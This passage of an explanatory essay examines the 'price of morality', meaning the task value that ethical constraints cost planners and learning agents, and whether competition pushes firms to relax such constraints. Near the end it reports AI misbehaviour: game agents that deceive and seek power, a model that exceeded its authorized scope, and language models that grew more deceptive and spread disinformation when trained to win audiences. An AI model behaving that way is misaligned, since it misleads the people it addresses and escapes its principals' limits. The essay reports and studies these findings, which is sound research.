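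That patient shows when a high price is evidence against a rule. If the task protects people, losing task value can harm them, and a theory that ignores this harm has left someone out. The argument against the rule is then the harm to the patient. The developer should measure that harm directly, since four minutes matter far more for some samples than for others. Sobel draws a similar distinction between treating demandingness as the flaw in a theory and treating it as a sign of some other flaw. The 94.43% price is useful as a sign of this kind, because it prompts a reader to examine the rule and find the mismatch between the definition and the simulation.

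### Choosing a theory because it is cheap

A low price of morality may mean only that the planner lacks information. Nashed and colleagues removed parts of the merging car's model and solved the problem again. When they replaced the part that predicts how the car's moves affect other drivers with a uniform guess, both the utilitarian car and the Golden Rule car always continued, at every tolerance. The price of morality fell to zero for both because the model no longer connected the car's choices with anyone's welfare.

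Missing information can also have the opposite effect. With its full model of where the other drivers are likely to be, the Golden Rule car had a permissible policy even at zero tolerance, but without that model it had none at any tolerance below 60.

A developer can also lower the price by counting fewer people as members of the moral community. The Golden Rule adds a set of conditions for each member, so removing cyclists can never raise the price and will sometimes reduce it. (Under utilitarianism the price could rise or fall, because removing one person's interests may change which action has the highest total utility.) Planning also takes longer with a larger community, so developers have a second reason to leave people out. Nashed and colleagues think an explicit list of stakeholders makes such omissions less likely, though the developer still writes the list.

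Svegliato and colleagues warn developers against choosing an ethical system because it is easy to implement. A low price should not be the first criterion either, though it is a reasonable last one. Kolker and colleagues use cost this way in their planner, whose final step picks the lowest-cost policy among those with the least non-acceptability. If a hospital judged that a night-time ban on the ward and a set of silent wheels protected patients' sleep equally well, the four minutes that the ban adds to each delivery would be a good reason to buy the wheels.

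## The price for agents that learn or plan imperfectly

The courier robot and the simulated car have exact prices because a linear program finds the best policy both with and without the rule. In a large task, no program can find either policy with certainty. An agent that learns a video game by trial and error ends up with a good policy, but nobody knows how much better the best one is. Researchers then compare two trained agents, one with the rule and one without, and the difference between their scores mixes the price with training error:

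measured gap = price + shortfall of the rule-following agent − shortfall of the unconstrained agent

An agent's shortfall is its regret relative to the best policy available to it. From the dock, the courier robot's best time is 10 minutes through the ward and 14 around it, so banning it from the ward has a price of 4 minutes. If the robot with the ban finds the best detour but the robot without it learns a 13-minute route, the measured gap is 1 minute. If the learned route takes 15 minutes, the gap is −1 minute and the ban seems to speed up deliveries. An exact price is never negative, but a measured gap is negative whenever the unconstrained agent's shortfall exceeds the price plus the constrained agent's shortfall.

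The gap is also too small if the rule-following agent sometimes breaks the rule, because it can then beat every policy that obeys.

### Three rules in a survival game

Singh and colleagues measured such gaps in Craftax, a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, unlocks better technology and tries to stay alive. They wrote three rules against conduct that was meant to earn points:

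- No Killing forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability forbids collecting more than 8 units of wood in a game.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

They trained agents to follow these rules by four methods:

- Fixed penalties subtract 10 points for each violation. In two of the three versions the game also ends early, at the first violation or the fourth.
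- A weight sweep multiplies the penalty by one of five weights, from 0.1 to 10.
- An adaptive cap limits the average number of violations per game to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The training program raises the penalty while the average is above the cap and lowers it while the average is below.
- A per-game budget removes nearly all the credit for a game's score once that game has more than the permitted number of violations, which is 0, 1, 2 or 4.

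Singh and colleagues ran 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting. Those three runs used different seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random choices. After training, they tested all the agents in the same version of the game, which counted violations but didn't penalize them. The scores are therefore in game points alone, as needed to measure the price of morality.

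The table shows results for No Killing. The last column gives estimated kills per game, which is the published number of kills per step times about 330 steps, the average game length inferred from the size of the test.

| Agent | Mean score | Gap | Games with a kill | Kills per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.1 | 0 | 95% | 2.4 |
| Lowest penalty weight | 35.3 | 1.8 | 76% | 1.0 |
| Average cap of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 2.7 | 48% | 0.5 |
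| Budget of one kill per game | 34.2 | 2.9 | 56% | 0.6 |
| Fixed penalty, game continues | 31.8 | 5.2 | 1% | under 0.01 |
| Budget of zero kills | 30.9 | 6.2 | 0% | under 0.01 |

Strict compliance lowered the score by 5.2 to 6.2 points under every method, or about 16% of the unconstrained score. Allowing an average of about half a kill per game roughly halved the loss.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gap of 5 to 6 points comes from the game rather than from any one method. The methods agree, so it is unlikely that a quirk of one of them produced the gap. But every agent had the same network and learning algorithm and trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison can't reveal a shortfall that they all share. If all the agents were slow to learn farming, for instance, the gap would include the points they lost by farming poorly.

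Training settings also affect scores. When Singh and colleagues changed the discount factor for the per-game agents from 0.99 to 1, the score on No Killing shifted by about 3 points, half of the gap, while compliance stayed the same.

If the unconstrained agent were optimal, the true price would be at most 5.2 points, because the best possible policy that obeys the rule scores at least as well as the best rule-obeying agent tested. But nobody knows the highest possible score in Craftax, so the price could be larger.

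### Equal averages and unequal worst games

The agents with the average cap and the per-game budget have almost the same score and gap. The gap was 2.72 ± 1.70 points with the cap and 2.90 ± 1.06 with the budget. This similarity is partly a mathematical necessity. The average score and the average number of violations are both weighted sums of the occupancy measures, so their best combinations form a convex curve, as with the duty rules in the driving study. An average cap can reach any point on that curve. A per-game budget can't beat the curve but could fall below it, because it restricts the agent more than a cap on the average does. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the budget fell below the curve.

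The averages don't show how violations are spread over games. An average of half a kill per game could come from one kill in every second game or five kills in every tenth game. Singh and colleagues therefore also measured the average number of kills in the worst tenth of each agent's games.

| Agent | Games with more than one kill | Kills per game in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per game | 0.4% | 1.04 |
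| Average cap of 0.5 kills | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Lowest penalty weight | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the budget kills in more than half of its games, so the figure for its worst tenth of games can't be below 1. It is 1.04, close to that minimum.

The difference comes from what a second kill costs. Under a weight or a cap, each kill costs the same number of points in training, so an agent that meets many cows in one game has a reason to kill many of them. With a per-game budget, the agent trains on

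u = g(v) × R − c × v

where R is the game's score, v is the number of violations and c is a small charge for each. The gate g(v) is about 1 while v is within the budget and about 0 beyond it. With a budget of one, the first kill costs the charge and the second costs almost the whole score.

To act on this, the agent must know how many violations it has already committed, so Singh and colleagues added running totals to its observations. To check whether the extra information alone explained the result, they also gave the totals to agents trained with penalty weights. Those agents' worst games were about as bad as before.

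The comparison with the lowest penalty weight exaggerates the benefit of the budget. The agent trained with that weight scored 1.1 points more and killed nearly twice as often on average, so its looser rule explains some of its bad games. Another agent trained with a penalty weight scored 32.9 and averaged only 1.18 kills in the worst tenth of its games. The comparison with the cap is fairer, and the difference there is small.

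It was larger for Sustainability. At equal scores, the agents with a budget took more than one unit of wood over the limit in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agents with a cap. But one seed failed to train properly, and the budget agents had little reason to use their allowance because an extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and training deducted 1 point for it.

How much these differences matter depends on the harm. Singh and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong target for killing creatures, because good conduct in one game doesn't restore a creature killed in another. They would accept an average for something like a power budget, where savings on one day make up for excess on the next.

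### A larger budget that earned nothing

Increasing the No Killing budget from one kill to two and then four did not raise the score, which went from 34.15 to 34.00 and then 33.24. Kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that the temptation is concentrated in the first kill.

The first table supports part of this. The agent gains between 4 and 6 points per kill as it goes from no kills to about half a kill per game, about 2.6 points per kill from there to one kill per game, and about 1.3 from there to the unconstrained 2.4 kills. Each further kill adds fewer points, as on the trade-off curves of exact planners.

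But kills after the first can still raise the score. The agent with the lowest penalty weight scored 35.3, and it had three or more kills in only 1.7% of its games. An agent with a budget of four could have played almost the same way and gained about 2 points. It could also have copied the agent with a budget of one, so the best score under the larger budget can't be lower. The flat scores therefore seem to come from training that did not find the better policy, or from chance differences among three seeds. A developer who took them as the shadow price would conclude that allowing more than one kill would not raise the score.

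### A rule with no price and a measured loss

Proportional Force forbids killing distant enemies, which the unconstrained agent rarely did. It killed about 1.4 of them per 100,000 steps, or one every 200 games or so. The price of the rule is therefore close to zero.

One group of agents still lost about 1.5 points under the rule. For these agents, Singh and colleagues fitted a function to pairs of games instead of writing down the budget formula. The games came from agents they had already trained, and they ranked each pair with an ethical rule of their own. For Proportional Force, no game in that collection had more than one violation, so the function was fitted without any examples of how bad several violations are. At a score of 40, it rated a game with three violations (−21.9) higher than a game with one (−26.2). The 1.5-point loss did not make the agents any safer. It came entirely from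 training, but in a table of gaps it would look like a loss caused by restraint.

The rule is also a poor test of proportionality because it measures distance rather than danger. An agent that kills an archer shooting from six squares away breaks the rule.

### A rule-following agent that did better

Planners can produce misleading gaps even without learning. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle on a 20 by 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, whom it must pick up within 45 time units and take to a safe place. The vehicle can carry two people. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule.

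The five agents share a planner and differ in when they may depart from its plan. The amoral agent never does. The deontic agent avoids hazard zones. The utilitarian agent picks up other victims nearby when this improves the overall outcome, as calculated by a formula. The utilitarian-deontic agent does both. The dutiful agent also does both, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

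Each agent attempted the same 1,000 random scenarios in two conditions. In the first, a move into a hazard cell takes six time units. In the second, it takes one, like any other move, but still breaks the rule. The table shows how often the agents rescued the assigned victim.

| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
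| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | little different | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards take no extra time to cross, the rule lowers the deontic agent's success rate by 18.9 percentage points. When they take longer to cross, the rule seems to raise it by 8.7 points, because the amoral agent drives straight through them and runs out of time.

An optimal amoral planner, which considers only the assigned victim, would avoid most hazard zones to save time. Crossing a zone four cells wide adds 20 time units, while driving around it usually adds four or fewer. The agent that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call amoral ignores this delay to its own task, so it's the wrong baseline for measuring the price of morality.

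Compared with an amoral planner that counted time properly, the rule would probably reduce rescues in both conditions. The zones cover about 18% of the grid, allowing for overlaps, so random placement would put about 18% of assigned victims inside one. The deontic agent fails in 18.9% of scenarios when hazards add no time, which suggests that it loses mainly the victims it may not drive to. The amoral planner would enter a zone only to reach someone inside, which takes at most two hazard cells, or 10 extra time units. The longest direct trip on the grid is 38 moves, so it would rarely miss the deadline of 45. It would rescue nearly every assigned victim, and the rule's price would be about 19 points instead of −8.7.

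The utilitarian agents also fall short of their own goal. When hazards caused no delay, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per scenario, despite following one more restriction than the utilitarian-deontic agent, which rescued 1.36. The formula covers only the period up to the next pickup, so it doesn't count a victim who dies later because of the detour. The dutiful agent's extra restriction, a check on its assigned victim, partly makes up for this. An exact planner that maximized the number of people rescued could not rescue more by adding such a restriction.

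Muñoz-Avila and colleagues set out to compare forms of moral disobedience. The simple amoral agent is a reasonable reference for this comparison because it shows what happens when an agent strictly obeys the user's plan. But the 8.7 points are not evidence that agents can follow ethical rules without losing performance.

### What the agent cannot see

In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in, but a real car may not know whether the pavement is crowded. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives imperfect observations and plans from its belief, the probability it assigns to each state. *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints* addresses this kind of planning, with ethical constraints added, for moving vehicles and robots.

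Exact planning is usually out of reach for such models, so the gap again includes planning error. Poor sensors can also raise the price itself. On the school street, suppose the car's sensor reports a quiet pavement on every quiet morning, but also on one crowded morning in ten. When the sensor reports "quiet", there is then a 2.4% chance that the pavement is crowded. If the rule allows no chance of driving past a crowd at 25 miles per hour, the car must drive at 15 every morning. Its average loss rises from 60 seconds to 137, although the rule and the street are the same.

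If the rule allowed such a breach on 2% of trips, the car could trust the sensor, and the average loss would fall to 58 seconds, which removes most of the increase. A better sensor would have nearly the same effect without the breaches. A developer who reports 137 seconds as the price of protecting children is therefore attributing the loss caused by a bad sensor to the rule.

### Scores for conduct without scores for the task

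Some benchmarks measure moral conduct carefully but don't publish the results needed to calculate the price of morality. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, loses 100 if a trolley hits it, and loses a little for each step. On the way it can pull levers or push bystanders. In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track.

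The moral score is separate from these points. Each ethical framework is a ranked list of norms. For example, "avoid causing direct personal harm to humans" may rank above "minimize the number of humans harmed". The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives each norm far more weight than all those below it. With two norms, the higher one counts 200 times as much as the lower.

Rosen and colleagues tested five kinds of agent on 14 combinations of framework and scenario. The table summarizes the agents' scores, with averages calculated from the published results.

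| Agent | Average moral score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus a moral penalty | 0.91 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Adaptive penalty | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.520 |

The simple penalty did best in every combination. Constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep each training update within a limit on moral cost, came next overall. The agent with an adaptive penalty, which uses the same general idea as the cap in Craftax, did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14 combinations and no better than the agent without moral training in 10. Because this agent did not behave morally, subtracting its task score from the unconstrained agent's would reveal little about the price of morality.

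The limit on moral cost, which Rosen and colleagues set to zero for both constrained methods, may be part of the problem. In a classic trolley dilemma someone dies whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet that limit, but the learning algorithm still returns a policy.

In one MoralityGym scenario, where the agent can push people, pull a lever or sacrifice itself, an agent acting at random earned a moral score of 0.955. An agent that wanders rarely pushes anyone, so it can score high without doing its task. MoralityGym's software calculates the average task reward alongside the moral score, but the paper tabulates only the moral scores. The published figures therefore show which training methods produce agents that follow the norms, but not how much task success agents lose by following them.

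### Text games and language models

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied the trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour in 2023 with a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI. It consists of professionally written text adventures from Choice of Games, in which the player chooses what the main character does. The benchmark records the points and achievements an agent earns, along with ethical violations such as deception.

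*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports that an agent trained on the game reward scored highest but had many more violations and sought more power. Adding an "artificial conscience", which steers the agent away from choices that a second model judges harmful, reduced both the violations and the score. The two agents differ mainly in the conscience, so this is a direct before-and-after comparison.

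Agents based on language models earned far fewer points than the trained agents and behaved better. This does not show that ethics has a large price, because the two kinds of agent differ in almost everything. A language model that has never practised the game may score poorly because it lacks skill. To measure the price, a researcher would have to run the same language model with and without the ethical instruction.

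*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a similar comparison in one MACHIAVELLI game. Overseers that score each action cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its unconstrained reward, averaged over ten seeds. The 24% loss is larger than the 16% loss in Craftax, even though some violations remained. These percentages depend on how each game awards points, so the difference doesn't show that acting ethically sacrifices more reward in text games.

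Newer tests for language models cover office-like work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a set of 4,128 scenarios in which groups of language-model agents must complete tasks and obey legal and security rules under pressure, such as an urgent deadline or an order from someone in authority. The benchmark measures the success rate and the compliance rate separately, then multiplies them. The product is convenient for ranking models but hides the trade-off between success and compliance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and complies 60% of the time gets 0.54, the same score as an agent with those rates reversed.

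The product of an agent's success rate and compliance rate is also not the share of tasks it completes lawfully. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its tasks and complies in half, so that the product is 0.25. It completes no tasks lawfully if it complies only when it fails, and half of them if it complies only when it succeeds. A benchmark could avoid this problem by counting the tasks that an agent completed within the rules. To measure the price, it would also have to run the same agents without the rules, because a low success rate under the rules may only mean that the tasks are hard.

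### What a sound measurement reports

The unconstrained agent needs as much tuning as the one that follows the rule. If the rule-following agent scores higher, making the gap negative, that is a sign that the unconstrained agent is poorly optimized, since it could always copy the other agent's policy. The researcher can use that policy as a better amoral baseline, but this only raises the gap to zero, which may still be far too low. In the rescue simulation, the gap would go from −8.7 points to 0, when the price is probably about 19. A researcher can do better by solving a small version of the task exactly and checking how close the trained agents come to the optimal values with and without the rule.

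Learned agents vary from run to run, so measuring the price takes several seeds. With three seeds, the gap of 2.72 points for the capped Craftax agents has a margin of 1.70, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4.4. That is enough to show that the rule lowers performance, but not whether the loss is smaller with one training method than another. Reporting each run separately also reveals failures such as the Sustainability seed that collapsed, which would show up in an average only as a higher price.

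Researchers should also report how well the rule-following agent complied in each game, alongside the gap. On No Killing, the agent lost only 1.8 points, but it still killed in 76% of its games. Craftax's own achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature in a game, so an agent that killed five cows would look the same as an agent that killed one. Singh and colleagues therefore counted deaths instead.

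Finally, readers need to know how often the unconstrained agent breaks the rule. If it almost never does, the rule has almost no price for that agent, and any sizeable loss comes from training. A high rate doesn't prove that the rule has a large price, since an equally good lawful option may exist. But this is the easiest check to run, because it needs only the unconstrained agent and a counter. It would have shown that the 1.5 points lost under Proportional Force were not a price of the rule.

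## Does the price create competitive pressure to relax constraints?

A company that sells or runs an autonomous system has competitors, and some of them may not follow its ethical rules. It is tempting to infer that the higher the price of a rule, the harder competition will push the company to relax it. That inference needs four premises:

1. The price is a loss to the deployer, the company that sells or runs the system.
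2. A rival without the constraint keeps the value that the deployer gives up.
3. Customers or investors reward task value more than compliance.
4. The violator doesn't pay for the harm that its violations cause.

If all four premises hold, each deployer gains by relaxing its rules. No planner study appears to draw this conclusion. The experiments that measured these prices for cars, robots and game agents include no competing firms, paying customers or fines, so evidence for the premises has to come from elsewhere.

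### A game between two firms

Suppose two robotaxi firms, A and B, earn 50 each while both obey a rule about school streets. If only one relaxes the rule, its cars are faster and it takes 10 from the other. Let c be the expected penalty for relaxing the rule, which is the cost of fines, lawsuits and lost permits multiplied by their probability. The table lists firm A's earnings first.

| | Firm B complies | Firm B relaxes |
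|---|---|---|
| Firm A complies | 50, 50 | 40, 60 − c |
| Firm A relaxes | 60 − c, 40 | 50 − c, 50 − c |

Relaxing earns A 60 − c instead of 50 if B complies, and 50 − c instead of 40 if B relaxes, so A gains in both cases when c is below 10. A firm therefore has a reason to relax even if it is certain that its rival will comply. With c at 4, both firms relax and earn 46 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had complied.

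If c is zero, the firms earn 50 either way and only the people on the pavement lose. Both firms might gain if faster cars attracted people who would otherwise have driven themselves. If each earned 55 − c after both relaxed, they would prefer that to joint compliance whenever c was below 5, and would have a reason to lobby against the rule.

A regulator can raise c by increasing either the fine or the chance of detection. A fine of 200 with a 2% chance of detection gives a c of 4. If the chance of detection is 6%, c is 12 and both firms comply.

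Firms that compete month after month could also try a truce, in which each complies until the other relaxes and then relaxes for good. Compared with complying, a firm that breaks the truce gains 10 − c in the first month and loses c in every later month. If each month's earnings count for γ times as much as those of the month before, the truce holds when

γ ≥ 1 − c/10

A truce requires γ to be at least 0.6 when c is 4, and at least 0.9 when c is 1. No truce holds when c is zero, because the threatened punishment costs the firms nothing. The firms must also be able to detect each other's violations, which is hard when the rule is a setting inside a planner.

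If a regulator prevents both firms from relaxing the constraint, or raises c above 10, both earn 50 and neither can take business from the other by speeding. On the school street from the first section, the constraint still adds an average of 60 seconds to each trip, whether one firm obeys it or both do. A rule that binds both firms therefore removes the competitive disadvantage of obeying without changing the price of morality.

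### A race between developers

In the two-firm game, a firm either complies or relaxes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI system, in which teams choose how much to relax. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

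Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/m. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n with n teams. The two are equal when

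s = m ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table gives the results for m = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Full precautions lower a team's score by one point in every row, but the chance of disaster ranges from zero to 80%. The pressure to relax precautions depends on how much a little extra risk improves a team's chance of winning, how many rivals it has and how much it minds losing to them. If m is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions, because capability matters more and skimping on safety gains them less.

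The race also differs from the two-firm game in that a team that causes a disaster suffers from it as much as everyone else. The teams still cut their precautions, so a competitor may take risks even when it would share in the harm.

Information about capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and m = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, for example, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

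Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that resembles this result. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September of that year, OpenAI, one of its main competitors, shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting. Neither case is a measurement of the price in the planner's sense, which requires comparing the best achievable task value with and without a rule.

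### Who loses the time

The planner's price is measured in the units of its task, so for a car it is mostly the passenger's time. Whether the deployer also loses depends on its business.

Slower cars directly hurt a robotaxi company because they complete fewer trips. In the worked example from the simulated city, the unconstrained car takes 157 seconds and the car that follows the long list of rules takes 190. A fleet with no wait between passengers would complete 17% fewer trips per hour under the rules. If each car waited 157 seconds between passengers, it would complete about 10% fewer.

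A carmaker has already been paid for the cars it sells, so slower driving takes up the owner's time and hurts the maker only if it reduces sales or subscriptions. The maker can also leave the choice of rule to the owner. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its owner's manual, describes five "speed profiles" for a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. "Sloth" keeps the car under the speed limit and is the default. "Chill" prefers slower lanes, "Standard" follows the flow of traffic, "Hurry" drives faster and changes lanes more often, and "Mad Max" drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

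The premise that a rival keeps the value also depends on who the rival is. All cars on a road have the same speed limit, so a rival can keep the time saved by speeding only where the police don't enforce the limit. In the United States, the most important rivals of a law-abiding car may be human drivers. *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'*, an article on the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, argues that Americans often treat speed limits as minimums. A rule for all automated cars would still leave their makers at a disadvantage against people who drive themselves.

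### What customers approve of and what they buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on customers. It reports six online surveys from 2015 that asked US residents about cars that must choose between killing pedestrians and sacrificing their own passenger.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% favoured sacrificing the passenger when it would save a single pedestrian.

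Participants were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to minimize casualties than one that would protect them. In one survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member, and 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several types of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

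This looks like the two-firm game with customers in place of firms. Each customer wants everyone else to buy the car that minimizes casualties. If both types were on sale, a firm that sold only the casualty-minimizing car would probably lose customers.

Regulation would not clearly solve the problem. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a government rule on sacrifice and 21 with one. A rule that bound every maker would put none of them at a disadvantage to the others, but buyers could still drive themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule might cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose that self-driving cars prevented 90% of road deaths and that the two medians were market shares, which they are not. Of every 100 deaths that would occur with only human drivers, 47 would remain without the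 rule and 81 with it. Even if the regulated cars never killed anyone, 79 would remain.

These surveys only partly support the premise about customers. They compare a passenger's life with the lives of strangers, whereas most prices in the driving experiments are measured in seconds or minutes. Someone who would not die to save ten strangers might be willing to arrive a minute later to protect one. Respondents were also stating intentions about cars that nobody could buy at the time. Bonnefon and colleagues note that their respondents don't necessarily represent the US population, and that attitudes early in a new public issue may not last.

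Tesla's speed profiles are closer to the choice that a planner's price describes, and the evidence on demand is mixed. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Tesla reposted a social media post praising the mode for weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace", which suggests the company thought customers wanted speed.

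But Tesla also made the slowest profile the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that many first-time users are alarmed when the car exceeds the limit soon after they turn the system on, and that a slow default also helps with regulators. Teslarati reports that many US drivers have asked Tesla to bring back a setting for the car's maximum speed, to stop or reduce its speeding, and that the company has shown no interest. Neither site gives numbers. The share of drivers who choose each profile would be much better evidence, but it would reflect the default as well as drivers' preferences.

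### Who pays for a violation

Drivers may want a speed cap because they pay the fines. In August 2026, police in Parker stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver said Full Self-Driving had been in control. According to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, the police replied that he was still legally responsible. Tesla takes the same position in its manual: "You are driving Model S at all times."

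The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes the same view of the driver's duties. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that when NHTSA contacted Tesla about Mad Max, it added that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A speeding ticket therefore costs the maker nothing directly, but it could still hurt sales, because a customer who expects tickets will pay less for a car that speeds. The premise that violations are free for the maker can thus undermine the premise that customers prefer speed, since customers who bear the penalty have a reason to reward compliance.

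Regulators can also act against the maker. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening record, lists 58 incidents in which the system broke traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports involve cars running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, defines the alleged defect as four kinds of violation, none of which is speeding: running red lights, driving the wrong way, using lanes improperly and ignoring signals or signs at railroad crossings.

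This is weak evidence that competition relaxes constraints. In the letter, NHTSA asks whether the system detects signals and signs correctly and warns the driver in time, which suggests the agency is looking for errors. A car that runs a red light because it misread the signal is not doing so to save time. A profile that makes the car drive faster is better evidence because it is a design choice. The penalties listed in the letter, up to about $139 million for a series of daily violations, are for failing to answer it. An investigation can still be expensive, since it may end in a recall.

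A robotaxi has no driver to take the blame. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA opened a file in October 2026 on a petition accusing Tesla's driverless cars of speeding through active school zones. The agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence so far is three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes or injuries, and NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to investigate. The reports don't establish whether the cars were following a setting or failed to recognize the zones. But if NHTSA finds a defect, the company that operates the cars will bear the cost, whereas the driver of a supervised car pays for a speeding ticket.

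The clearest case of a regulator changing the incentive comes from Europe, where Tesla's system let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* reports that in June 2026 Sweden asked for any margin above the limit to be removed, and Germany made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on a lower maximum speed and a new name for the system. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests around Brussels in which a road-safety group found that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tried.

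In November, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved reducing the margin to 10%. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts. A Romanian article, *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*, reports that Tesla accepted the change to win approval across the EU. In terms of the two-firm game, the risk of losing a market pushed c above anything Tesla could gain from faster cars.

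The change also reduces the time a driver can save by speeding. In a 30 km/h zone, a kilometre takes 120 seconds at the limit, 109 at the new maximum of 33 km/h and 80 at the old maximum of 45 km/h, so the most a driver can save falls from 40 seconds per kilometre to 11. With the fastest permitted setting as the amoral baseline, the relative price of obeying the limit falls from 50% to 10%. But the condition applies only to Tesla's system, so Tesla would still be at a disadvantage against any rival that regulators allowed a larger margin.

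### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, directly tested whether competition makes AI systems behave worse. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another language model, chose the message it preferred from each pair.

El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. One used the model's own winning messages. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They scored each trained model by how often it beat its untrained version, where 50% is a tie. A third model checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product.

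El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models did this even though El and Zou had instructed them to be truthful.

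The sales and election figures combine results from different training runs. The table shows the gains above 50% beside the share of messages with false content in the same run.

| Task | Model and training | Gain (points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, winning messages | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
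| Sales | Qwen, winning messages | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, winning messages | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
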